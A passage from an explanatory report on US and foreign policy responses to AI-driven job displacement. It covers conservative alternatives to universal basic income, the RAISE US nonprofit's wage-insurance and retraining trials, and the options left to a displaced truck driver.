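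Prominent Republicans are also looking for alternatives to a UBI. Paul Ryan, a former House speaker, says a commission on AI and employment is seeking policies that would make a UBI unnecessary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Up to 50 Million Jobs Could Be Vulnerable to AI*. He has also promoted a plan for new safety-net pilots. Santens (2026), in *Conservatives Demonized UBI as Programmable Currency. Then They Proposed Exactly That*, objects that the pilots would control what recipients buy and impose requirements on their behavior.

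More is happening in the states. Raimondo and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, founded a nonprofit called RAISE US in June to test ways of keeping people employed. It began with more than $500 million (Boak 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*), and Raimondo has since put the total at $750 million. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so the worry about depending on technology firms also applies to this alternative.

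The group plans to try new forms of unemployment insurance, training, apprenticeships and incentives for companies to move workers into other jobs instead of firing them. Raimondo says in Brown University's *Gina Raimondo shares economic insights during talk at Brown* (2026) that "nobody has the answer, including me," and promises to measure what works. Santens finds it absurd to spend so much on training when Raimondo herself has called past federal retraining ineffective. He has a point about the average program, but he cites the Mathematica evaluation of trade assistance without mentioning Hyman's much more favorable result.

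Outside the US, no national government appears to have adopted a cash payment specifically for workers displaced by AI. Swiss voters rejected a universal basic income in 2016, and France has chosen to make permanent its job program for the long-term unemployed. In Britain, the GMB union was still asking for a transition fund three months before self-driving taxis arrived in London.

For the example driver, the most likely source of new cash is therefore a state trial of wage insurance. RAISE US is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. UPS, which employs many truckers, is one of the companies involved. A driver elsewhere would have to rely on ordinary unemployment insurance and whatever an employer or union had agreed to provide.
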